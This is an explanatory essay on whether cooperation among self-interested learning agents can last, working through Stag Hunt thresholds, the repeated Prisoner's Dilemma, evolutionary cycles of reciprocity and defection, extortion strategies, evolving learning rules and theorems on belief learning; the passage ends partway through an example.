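# Can cooperation between self-interested learning agents last, and what makes a partner predictable enough to depend on?

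## The question, the two basic games and what predictability means

Self-interested agents cooperate when they act together in a way that leaves each better off than it would be alone, although each pursues only its own payoff. The agents can be people, firms, species or computer programs. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines a cooperation problem as one where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Two agents that cooperate today may later stop, and cooperation is harder to sustain if they keep changing.

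When two cooperating agents are both still learning, each adapts to what the other does, and each adaptation changes what is best for the other. This process is called coevolution. The agents may keep cooperating. They may become independent, meaning that they stop relying on each other and settle for a safe payoff that needs no partner. Or one may exploit the other, taking the benefit of cooperation while giving less or nothing in return.

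### Why a learning partner is a moving target

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a payoff for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high payoffs. The agent needs a record of which actions brought high payoffs, but it doesn't need to understand its partner. Natural selection can produce much the same change without learning. Individuals keep the behaviour they have, but those with higher payoffs leave more offspring, so the mix of behaviours in the population shifts. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod counts trial-and-error learning, imitation of successful players and blind selection as alternative ways for cooperation to develop.

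All of these work best when the surroundings stay the same, but a partner that is also adapting keeps changing. A partner that was reliable nine times in ten last month may no longer be. This drift is called non-stationarity. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares the situation to training a puppy, where both the puppy's current behaviour and what it will learn from its owner's reactions matter.

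Many learning programs ignore that second part. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, describe the standard method, in which each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its environment. Such an agent, called a naive learner, adjusts to its partner's current behaviour but ignores its own effect on what the partner learns. When two naive learners meet, each wrongly treats the other as fixed. As Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Price of Paranoia*, every update that one agent makes shifts the mix of actions its partner will play.

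### The Stag Hunt and the cooperation threshold

The Stag Hunt is the simplest game for working out how much unreliability an agent can tolerate before it should give up on a partner. It comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who need each other to catch a deer but are tempted by a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) adds an example from Hume about two men in a rowing boat. If both row, they get where they want to go, but a man who rows while the other sits idle wastes his effort.

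Ganguly and colleagues use a stag hunt in which an agent gets 5 if it hunts stag with its partner and −5 if it hunts stag but its partner doesn't. An agent that acts alone gets 2, whatever its partner does. This 2 is the outside option, the payoff an agent can secure without anyone's help.

Both hunting is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone: a switch would turn 5 into 2. Both acting alone is an equilibrium too, since a switch would turn 2 into −5. The choice between them depends on what each agent expects of the other. Write r_c for the payoff of joint hunting, r_h for acting alone and r_s for hunting alone, and let q be the probability that the partner hunts. Hunting then pays, on average,

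q × r_c + (1 − q) × r_s

and acting alone pays r_h. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the cooperation threshold:

p* = (r_h − r_s) / (r_c − r_s) = (2 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.70

A partner who hunts 80% of the time is worth relying on, because hunting with that partner pays 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 on average, which beats 2. With a partner who hunts 60% of the time the average falls to 1, and the agent does better alone. (The calculation assumes an agent that cares only about the average. One that dislikes risk would ask for more than 70%.)

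If the outside option rises from 2 to 4 and everything else stays the same, the threshold becomes (4 + 5) / 10 = 0.90. The partner who hunts 80% of the time still offers an average of 3, but that is now less than the outside option. The better an agent does alone, the more reliable its partner must be, so a pair can gradually stop cooperating without either agent behaving badly. Some species seem to have left old partnerships in roughly this way. The threshold also depends on how much an agent loses when its partner lets it down. If hunting alone gave 0 instead of −5, with the outside option back at 2, the threshold would be only 0.40.

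The threshold also separates the starting beliefs that lead learners to hunt from those that lead them not to. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe agents that hold a belief about their partner, choose the best reply to it and revise it after each round. If both beliefs start above p*, both agents hunt, each sees the other hunt, and the beliefs rise. If both start below p*, neither agent hunts and the beliefs fall. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the details of the learning rule. At a threshold of 0.70, only the top 30% of the range of beliefs favours hunting.

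Near the threshold, an agent also learns little from experience about whether to hunt. At exactly 70% reliability, hunting and acting alone pay the same on average, but a single hunt returns either 5 or −5, a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Ganguly and colleagues argue that the root of the problem is that the signal about which action is better vanishes as the average payoffs converge. Watching a partner for ten rounds also gives only a rough estimate of its reliability. A partner who hunts 80% of the time will hunt six times or fewer in about one of eight such samples, and one who hunts 60% of the time will hunt eight times or more in about one of six. An agent can therefore leave a good partner after a run of bad luck, and training experiments do show learners losing cooperation in Stag Hunts.

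### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

In this Stag Hunt, an agent that expects its partner to hunt does best by hunting too. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on groups of learning agents, attributes defection in the Stag Hunt to fear that the partner will not cooperate, and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma to both fear and greed. Greed is the motive for exploiting a partner who cooperates, so the Stag Hunt gives agents no reason to do so.

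In Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points a round, which is less than the 3 each player gets when both cooperate.

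Repetition changes the problem, because a player can make its later moves depend on what the other has done. Four strategies come up again and again in the research:

- Always-cooperate and always-defect do what their names say, regardless of the other player.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the opening round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever.

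If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Theorists therefore usually assume that each round is followed by another with a fixed probability δ. With δ at 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average.

Suppose that the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

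3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.5

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, since the remaining game is the same from every round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, gives the general condition under which defecting brings no gain, δ ≥ g / (1 + g). Here g measures the temptation to defect, and is the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by what mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection. In this game g is 2 / 2 = 1, so δ must be at least 1/2.

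Tit-for-tat's milder punishment is easier to recover from but deters less, so sustaining cooperation requires a somewhat longer future. A player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. This earns 5 and then 0, whereas steady cooperation earns 3 in each round. Defecting once is therefore unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ must be at least two-thirds.

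Letting players leave also changes the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes an optional version in which either player can decline to play, leaving both with a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. One of its examples is a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading grooming with a partner. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player facing a defector does better to leave. If leaving pays 2 a round and players respond to a defection by leaving for good, a defector gets 5 once and then 2 a round instead of 1. The minimum continuation probability that sustains cooperation rises from one-half to two-thirds. A better outside option therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain by reducing the punishment for defection, whereas in the Stag Hunt it does so by making a given partner less attractive.

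### How the repeated dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt

A continuation probability above 0.5 makes cooperation possible. It does not make it happen, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any δ. A player choosing between grim trigger and always-defect has to guess which of them the partner will use. The expected totals over a whole game are these:

| Continuation probability | Own strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
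|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Grim trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | Always-defect | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | Grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| 0.75 | Always-defect | 8 | 4 |

In each pair of rows, the best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger and the best reply to always-defect is always-defect, but the cooperative pairing gives higher payoffs, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Skyrms made the same point with slightly different payoffs. He concluded that the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of cooperation in the dilemma into the problem of trust in the Stag Hunt, rather than solving it.

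The trust a player needs in order to cooperate falls as the game becomes more likely to continue. At a continuation probability of 0.6, grim trigger gains 1 point over always-defect if the partner is cooperative and loses 1 point if not, so the player must think the partner at least 50% likely to be cooperative. At 0.75, the possible gain is 4 points and the possible loss is still 1, so 20% is enough. At 0.9, the minimum is about 6%. At 0.5, the lowest value at which grim trigger is an equilibrium, the player would have to be certain. The 2016 survey uses this minimum belief to measure how well cooperation stands up to doubt about the other player. The figures also hold for tit-for-tat, since it behaves exactly like grim trigger against a player who always defects, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

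The calculation partly supports both Axelrod and Skyrms, though they seem to disagree. Axelrod writes that the foundation of cooperation "is not really trust, but the durability of the relationship". Durability matters most in a long enough relationship, where a player needs only a slight belief that the partner will cooperate. But some belief is always needed, and in short relationships the players have little else to go on. The calculation also allows the partner only two strategies, while a real partner could have any number, including cooperating for a while and then defecting.

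### Predicting what a partner does and how it reacts

The thresholds in the two games apply to different beliefs. In the Stag Hunt, the 0.70 threshold applies to an agent's forecast of its partner's next move. Action predictability is how well an agent can make such forecasts. In the repeated dilemma, the 0.2 threshold applies to an agent's belief about its partner's whole strategy, including what the partner would do after a defection that may never happen. Response predictability is how well an agent can forecast its partner's reactions to what the agent does.

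A player's moves can look random to an observer and still be predictable to its partner. If a tit-for-tat player is matched with a partner who cooperates at random half the time, its moves look random to anyone who sees only those moves, but the partner can predict every one because each copies the partner's own previous move.

An unconditional cooperator is perfectly predictable in both senses, which makes it easy to exploit. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a player who cooperates with it throughout earns 12, while one who defects throughout earns 20 and leaves it with nothing. Against grim trigger, the same two choices earn 12 and 8. Yet the forecast for the opening round is the same for both partners, since each is certain to cooperate. A player who knows it faces one of the two, but not which, should expect to earn more by cooperating only if it puts the chance of grim trigger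 above two-thirds. So a self-interested agent can be certain of its partner's next move and still have reason to exploit it.

Always-defect is as easy to predict as tit-for-tat, but it is useless as a partner. Whether a player is safe to depend on is a matter of what it will predictably do as much as how accurately others can predict it. A tit-for-tat player's partner can be sure that it will return both cooperation and defection, and if δ is high enough, this makes steady cooperation the partner's best policy. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments. He lists clarity among the properties that helped strategies succeed, because the other player could recognise the pattern and adapt to it. He also lists provocability, the readiness to answer an uncalled-for defection, and admits that its value surprised him.

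His best-known historical case shows both kinds of predictability. On the western front in 1915, soldiers in some sectors reserved the hour from eight to nine in the morning for private business, a regularity of action that both sides could plan around. They also refrained from shelling the ration wagons behind the enemy's trenches because they predicted the enemy would respond by shelling theirs. The units had to stay opposite each other for long periods for this to work, but they did not need to like each other.

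Response predictability is the harder of the two to acquire. While both sides cooperate, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce the same record, so a player cannot tell from a long history of cooperation which of them the partner is using. The player has to defect to find out, and the effect on its expected total depends heavily on the partner's strategy. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a single defection followed by a return to cooperation raises the expected total from 12 to 14 against an unconditional cooperator and lowers it to 11.75 against tit-for-tat. Against grim trigger, the defection ends cooperation permanently, and the player can expect a total of no more than 8.

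All these strategies are fixed rules, but a learning partner's rule changes, and the trial itself may change it. An unconditional cooperator that learned by reward would get 0 a round from an exploiter and would eventually discover that defecting gets it 1.

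## Evolutionary models of how reciprocal cooperation decays and recovers

Evolutionary models follow a population of players instead of a pair. Each individual plays a fixed strategy against the others. Selection or imitation spreads the strategies with higher payoffs, and mutation occasionally adds a new one. Cooperation can appear, spread and collapse in such a population.

### How drift removes the threat of retaliation

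Suppose that everyone plays tit-for-tat in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with a continuation probability of 0.75, and that nobody makes mistakes. The expected totals for the three basic strategies are these:

| Own strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Always-cooperate | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 8 | 20 | 4 |

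A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 8 from each of them, while they earn 12 from each other, so defection dies out. A lone always-cooperator earns 12 from each, the same as the players around it, so selection neither favours nor removes its strategy. The share of always-cooperators then rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. In a population of N individuals, the descendants of one neutral mutant eventually take over with probability 1/N. Most such mutants die out, but over enough generations one of them will spread.

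When always-cooperators make up a share y of the population, a new defector earns 8(1 − y) + 20y, or 8 + 12y. This exceeds 12 when y is more than one-third, and defectors then multiply. Until then, everyone cooperates in every round, so action predictability stays perfect even as the share of players who would retaliate, and so make defection unprofitable, falls.

The effect of an invasion by defectors depends on how far the drift has gone. Against a defector, an always-cooperator earns 0 and a tit-for-tat player earns 3, so an invasion also raises tit-for-tat's share of the remaining cooperators. Theorists usually model these changes with the replicator equation, in which each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the gap between its payoff and the population average. For these payoffs, the equation has a second boundary, where two-thirds of the population always cooperates. Above it,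 a few defectors take over entirely. If half the population always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, a few defectors grow to about a quarter of the population and then vanish, leaving always-cooperators at about 14%. Regular small invasions therefore help protect reciprocators by removing some of the unconditional cooperators, whose share could otherwise drift past two-thirds during a long period without invasions.

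Tit-for-tat has difficulty spreading in a population of defectors. A lone tit-for-tat player scores 3 against each defector, while defectors score 4 against each other. Tit-for-tat does better than defection only when it makes up more than 20% of the population, which is also the minimum belief that made cooperation worthwhile at this continuation probability. It can reach that share only by chance, which has more effect in small populations.

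### How long each phase lasts

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied three strategies in finite populations with mutation and selection. The populations cycled from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back. The average over time could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat, even though always-defect was the only strict equilibrium in the model and theory for infinitely large populations would suggest that defection wins. A strict equilibrium here is a strategy that scores higher against itself than any other strategy scores against it.

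How much time a population spends in each state depends on how easily the next strategy in the cycle takes over. A calculation with the payoffs above shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. It assumes 100 players and mutations so rare that one strategy takes over before the next mutant appears. A player compares its average payoff per round with another player's and switches to the other's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−σd)), where d is the other's payoff advantage and σ is the strength of selection.

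| Strength of selection (σ) | Chance that one tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors | Time in tit-for-tat | Time in always-cooperate | Time in always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 22% | under 1% | 78% |

A neutral mutant in this population has a 1% chance of taking over. When selection is weak, tit-for-tat has a higher chance than that, so the population leaves defection sooner than it drifts out of reciprocity. Under strong selection, the first few tit-for-tat players are at too great a disadvantage for this to happen. Enlarging the population to 1,000 while keeping σ at 0.1 has a similar effect and cuts the share of time the population spends in tit-for-tat to about 27%. Always-cooperate has a very small share in both rows, because defectors replace it almost as soon as it appears.

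Whether cooperation evolves also depends on how mutation is modelled. Many models assume that every strategy is equally likely to arise by mutation, and *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* found that other reasonable assumptions lead to less cooperation. In a model where strategies are probabilities that change gradually, *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that populations ended up either cooperating or defecting, depending on the mutation rate, the replacement rate and the players' memory.

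### Why no strategy resists every invader

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, any rare mutant does worse. Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies could meet this standard. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that does not randomise, can meet it.

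Selection cannot separate two strategies that differ only in how they respond to defection until a strategy that defects appears. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, are such a pair. They get different payoffs against suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Tit-for-tat gets about 8.6 because the two players alternate in punishing each other. Tit-for-two-tats gets 9 because it ignores the opening defection and both players cooperate from then on. If mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, tit-for-two-tats will gain on tit-for-tat.

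García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved more generally that when the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium of a repeated game of this kind has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. They call this an indirect invasion. For example, always-cooperate can drift into a population playing tit-for-tat, which then allows defectors to take over.

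Populations can also leave defection through indirect invasions. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) gives an example that begins with a population of defectors. Suspicious tit-for-tat can drift in because it never cooperates first and so earns the same 4 as everyone else. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner earns only 2.25 against a defector but 9 against suspicious tit-for-tat, so it starts to spread when suspicious players exceed about 26% of the population.

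In their 2018 paper, García and van Veelen also tested the theory in simulations with 512 and 1,024 individuals, a continuation probability of 0.75 and one mutation per 10,000 individuals per generation. The strategies were small computing machines whose memory could grow without a fixed limit. Cooperation and defection kept alternating. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated cognition may do little to stop the cycles, and that the way mutation explores new strategies matters more. Their argument assumes that the population is large enough for selection to work reliably but small enough for drift, and that players make their moves without error.

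Mistakes create situations that would otherwise never arise. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always-defect meets this condition, but tit-for-tat doesn't, because retaliating after a partner's accidental defection earns about 11.4 from that point on, while letting it pass earns 12. In a very long game with rare mistakes, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points a round instead of 3. An always-cooperator in a population of tit-for-tat players scores higher than they do, so always-cooperate no longer needs drift to spread.

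Win-stay, lose-shift copes better with mistakes. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. Two players who use it return to cooperation two rounds after an accidental defection. If one of them defects by accident against an always-cooperator, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, which prevents always-cooperators from spreading by drift. Its weakness is against unconditional defectors, because it cooperates with them every second round. With these payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75, a defector earns 13.1 against it, more than the 12 that two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn against one another. The defector has some advantage at any continuation probability below 1.

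### Extortion and generosity

Tit-for-tat never does better than its partner. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some equally simple strategies can guarantee their user the larger share of any gain, however the partner plays. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Let s_X and s_Y be the two players' average payoffs per round in a game that goes on indefinitely. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where mutual defection pays 1, X extorts Y by enforcing

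s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1), with χ greater than 1

With χ at 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's. X can achieve this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating with a defector, 7/26 after exploiting a cooperator, and 0 after mutual defection. If Y always defects, both get 1. If Y cooperates at random half the time, Y gets 1.52 and X gets 2.56. Y does best by always cooperating, but then Y gets 1.91 and X gets 3.73, whereas two cooperators would get 3 each. A partner whose responses are known in advance can therefore still exploit the other player.

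Learning agents can arrive at extortion through training, but evolving populations tend to eliminate it. Two extortioners who meet end up defecting against each other and get 1 each, while an always-cooperator among them gets 1.91 from every encounter. With these payoffs, the extortioners do better on average than a single always-cooperator only in a population of fewer than four, where exploiting it provides a large part of their average payoff. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* likewise found that extortion can be stable only below a critical population size. García and van Veelen describe extortion as a possible catalyst for cooperation, but never a lasting outcome of evolution.

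A generous strategy reverses the arrangement. It ties the payoffs to mutual cooperation, which pays 3, and takes the larger share of any shortfall:

s_X − 3 = χ(s_Y − 3), again with χ greater than 1

When χ is 2, one such strategy cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.8 after exploiting its partner, 0.3 after being exploited and 0.2 after mutual defection. Against an unconditional defector it averages 0.78 per round and the defector averages 1.89. The defector would have averaged 3 by cooperating, which is what two generous players each earn against one another. In a large population that already uses the strategy, almost every encounter is between two of its users, so a strategy's success depends more on what it earns against itself than on whether it outscores a rival.

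Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, build on earlier results showing that strategies of this cooperative type dominate when the payoffs are fixed. They call a strategy robust if, once it is common, selection favours no mutant. In their version of the dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost C to give its partner a benefit B. To be robust, a cooperative strategy must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and its forgiveness must stay within limits set by how reliably it retaliates. The limit after mutual defection, for example, is

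p_dd < (B/C − 1)(1 − p_cd)

where p_dd is the probability of cooperating after mutual defection and p_cd the probability of cooperating after being exploited. Generosity is compatible with robustness as long as some retaliation remains. Always-cooperate has a p_cd of 1, so it fails the test, and drift towards it is still a risk.

### When the payoffs evolve too

The limits on forgiveness tighten as the ratio of benefit to cost falls. Stewart and Plotkin let mutations change payoffs as well as strategies, and assumed that any increase in the benefit of cooperation also raises its cost. In their main simulations, populations of 100 started with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and each extra unit of cost added 1.25 units of benefit.

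At first nearly everyone cooperates, so a mutant that raises both the cost and the benefit of cooperation gains. For example, if the cost rises from 1 to 5 and the benefit from 3 to 8, mutual cooperation pays 3 instead of 2. But the ratio of benefit to cost falls from 3 to 1.6, so fewer cooperative strategies are robust and more defecting ones are, until defectors dominate. Average payoffs often fell during the simulations, even though each change had benefited cooperators when it occurred and mutual cooperation would have paid more than ever.

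The collapse also occurred under weak selection and when payoff mutations were rarer than strategy mutations. It did not occur when benefits rose and costs stayed the same, or when costs rose faster than benefits and each mutation affected only its carrier's payoffs. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed trade-off between benefits and costs. The authors' example from nature is marine bacteria that share iron-gathering molecules, where a better system for absorbing the molecules brings more benefit but uses more energy.

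In another version of the model, cooperators could evolve to recover part of the benefit they lost when they met a defector. Defection took over again, but the few remaining cooperators then gained from recovering more of their losses. Eventually, cooperating with a defector gave a higher payoff than mutual defection, and most populations settled into taking turns cooperating and defecting.

### When learning rules evolve

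The strategies discussed so far stay fixed during an individual's lifetime. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models selection on the rules players use to revise their strategies. The same two players play one repeated game after another. Between games, each considers a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change if the new strategy would have earned more against the partner's current strategy, which makes the selfish learner a naive learner.

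Under the rival rule, "fairness-mediated team learning", the learner mostly accepts changes that raise the two players' combined payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart.

The rules were first tested in a game where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Starting from random strategies, about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. Replacing one of the two with a fairness-mediated learner led most pairs to cooperate. This worked even when both began by always defecting, a state that two selfish learners never left. When both defect, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fairness-mediated learner tries some cooperation. If the partner exploits it, it responds to the payoff gap by moving towards cooperating only on conditions,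 and under the right conditions cooperation becomes the selfish partner's best reply.

The evolutionary contest then depends on how long the learners have before selection compares their payoffs. In this game, selfish learning won if they had fewer than about 20 learning steps. For somewhat longer periods, whichever rule was already common won. After about 60 steps, the fairness-mediated rule won even when only one player in a thousand started with it. Given enough time, it also displaced selfish learning in the Stag Hunt and in every variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma tested. Selfish learning could survive in games where selfish pairs already reached the highest total payoff, for instance by settling on an arrangement that favoured one of them. The fairness-mediated rule needed both of its aims, because learners who cared only about the total payoff were exploited, while those who cared only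 about fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs.

The winning rule gives weight to the partner's payoff, but it spreads only because its users earn more for themselves. Selection on an agent's own payoff can thus produce agents that are not self-interested in how they learn. Two features of the model make this outcome easier to reach. First, a learner can calculate exactly what a changed strategy would have earned against its partner, which real learners can rarely do. Second, only two learning rules compete, so no third rule can spread by drift among the fair-minded learners and leave them open to an exploiter, as always-cooperate does among reciprocators.

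McAvoy and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people. They reanalysed an experiment in which participants unknowingly played against a program that was either generous or extortionate. In both cases, participants would have earned the most by cooperating fully. They cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, the rate had risen to 85% against the generous program but only to 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were facing a computer, which fits McAvoy and colleagues' view that people were refusing an unfair split.

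Learning from one's own payoffs can also help cooperation under some learning rules. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2011), each player has an aspiration level that moves towards its recent payoffs. A player tends to repeat an action that yields more than this level and to change one that yields less. In the model, each player received 4 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator received 5 and the cooperator received 0. Players with low aspirations are satisfied with mutual defection, and their aspirations settle at 2.

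A mistake can then restore cooperation. If the first player cooperates by accident, the second gets 5, and its aspiration rises above 2, so mutual defection no longer satisfies it. The second player then tries cooperating and is exploited in turn, which raises the first player's aspiration too. If both aspirations are still above 2, both players switch to cooperation. This requires aspirations to move by less than about 18% of the gap between payoff and aspiration in each round. If they move faster, the low payoff from being exploited cancels the earlier rise.

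Over a wide range of settings in Tanabe and Masuda's model, populations that began without cooperation evolved it only if players could learn. Tanabe and Masuda do not claim that learning helps in general. Pairs of learners often end up in mutual defection, and they point out that a learner who is still exploring may look random to its partner, and the rational reply to a random player is to defect.

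### Inferring what a partner values

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that responds to its partner's apparent motives rather than to the last move alone. The agent, called the Bayesian Reciprocator, chooses the action with the highest value of

own payoff + b × partner's payoff

where b is its current belief, between 0 and 1, that the partner follows this same rule. It starts with b at 0.5. If it can pay 1 to give its partner 3, it does so whenever 3b is greater than 1, that is, when b is above one-third.

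After each action by the partner, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about whether the partner is selfish, altruistic or another Reciprocator. Suppose actions go wrong 2.5% of the time and a new partner keeps its money without provocation. A selfish player would nearly always do this and a Reciprocator almost never would, so the agent's belief b that the partner is a Reciprocator falls from 0.5 to about 0.025, and the agent stops giving. If the partner keeps its money after the agent has done so, the refusal might be retaliation, so the agent doesn't draw the same conclusion. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to estimate what the partner believes about it. The model avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that both players have seen the same events and know it.

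The Reciprocator competed against other strategies in evolving populations of ten. In one set of competitions, the number of options and the payoffs varied from one encounter to the next, and its rivals were selfish players and unconditional altruists. The Reciprocator was the most common type when pairs met at least three times. With nine encounters, it remained the most common as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors. It also outcompeted players who tried to keep their payoffs equal to their partners'. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, its rivals included always-defect; always-cooperate; tit-for-tat; a more forgiving tit-for-tat; win-stay, lose-shift; and extortion strategies. It was the most common strategy in nearly all the settings tested, and populations that included it sustained cooperation at higher error rates and lower benefit-to-cost ratios than populations without it.

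Mistakes in perception did more damage to cooperation than mistakes in action. When players met only once but could watch each other's dealings with third parties, cooperation survived even when more than 20% of actions went wrong, but selfish players won if observers misperceived 7.5% of actions or more. Two observers who see different things form different beliefs, while each assumes that the other agrees.

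These results are consistent with the claim that sophisticated cognition cannot end the cycles. The theorem on indirect invasions concerns error-free games with an unlimited supply of new strategies, whereas the Reciprocator faced a limited list of rivals and began with every one of them among its hypotheses. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report long-run shares of the population because invasions can still set off cycles. Their agent also had the most trouble telling altruists from other Reciprocators, and confusion between these two types starts the decay of tit-for-tat. In private games it quickly identified selfish partners but was slow to make this distinction, since both types began by cooperating. It learned the difference faster when it could watch them deal with others, because altruists kept giving to players already known to be selfish.

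## Theorems on whether one learner can predict another

Unlike the Bayesian Reciprocator, most learners don't start with a list that includes every type of partner they will meet. Game theorists have studied players who begin with some belief about each other's strategies, revise it by Bayes' rule and always play a best reply to it. Whether these players learn to predict each other depends largely on what their initial beliefs leave out.

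### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

The main positive result is in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). It covers infinitely repeated games with any number of players, who know their own payoffs, see all past moves and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. A player's belief contains a grain of truth if it gives any positive probability to the strategies the other players are using. If this holds for every player, they eventually forecast the course of play accurately, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game.

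Suppose a player thinks there is a 1% chance that its partner always cooperates and a 99% chance that it tosses a coin in every round. The partner then cooperates ten times in a row. A coin-tosser would do that only once in 1,024 tries, so Bayes' rule raises the 1% to 91%, and the player now expects cooperation in the next round with a probability of about 96%. If the player had given always-cooperate zero probability, its forecast would still be 50% after a thousand rounds of cooperation.

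Learners can reach an equilibrium without cooperating. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.75 each believe the other uses either grim trigger or always-defect. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of grim trigger is at least 20%. If both players put that chance at 30%, they both play grim trigger, see each other cooperate and go on cooperating. If both put it at 10%, they both defect. Each then sees the other defect, rules out grim trigger and correctly predicts defection from then on. In both cases, the players satisfy the condition and reach an equilibrium.

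The theorem also guarantees less about response predictability than about action predictability. The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* points out that a player's predictions about how its partner would react to a deviation can stay badly wrong forever. For example, two unconditional cooperators might each be 95% sure that the other plays grim trigger and only 5% sure that it cooperates unconditionally. Cooperating earns 12 against either strategy, while each player expects to earn 8.6 by defecting throughout, so neither ever defects. Their moves never reveal which strategy they use, so the 95% never changes. An outsider would see the moves of an equilibrium, yet either player could raise its total from 12 to 20 by defecting throughout.

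### Beliefs that leave out the believer's own strategy

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because no belief can prepare a player for every possible partner. Nachbar gives a short proof in a 1996 draft of his work on the subject. For any rule that forecasts whether a partner will play Left or Right, there is a possible partner who plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of 50% or less, and Right otherwise. The rule never gives more than a 50% probability to the move this partner makes. A player can therefore learn to predict only some of the possible strategies, and it needs its partner's strategy to be one of them.

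Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this can fail even for beliefs that look open-minded. In one example from the draft, two players each choose heads or tails, and each gains 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Each believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a coin every round. A best reply is to play either side in the first round and then always play whatever the other played in that round.

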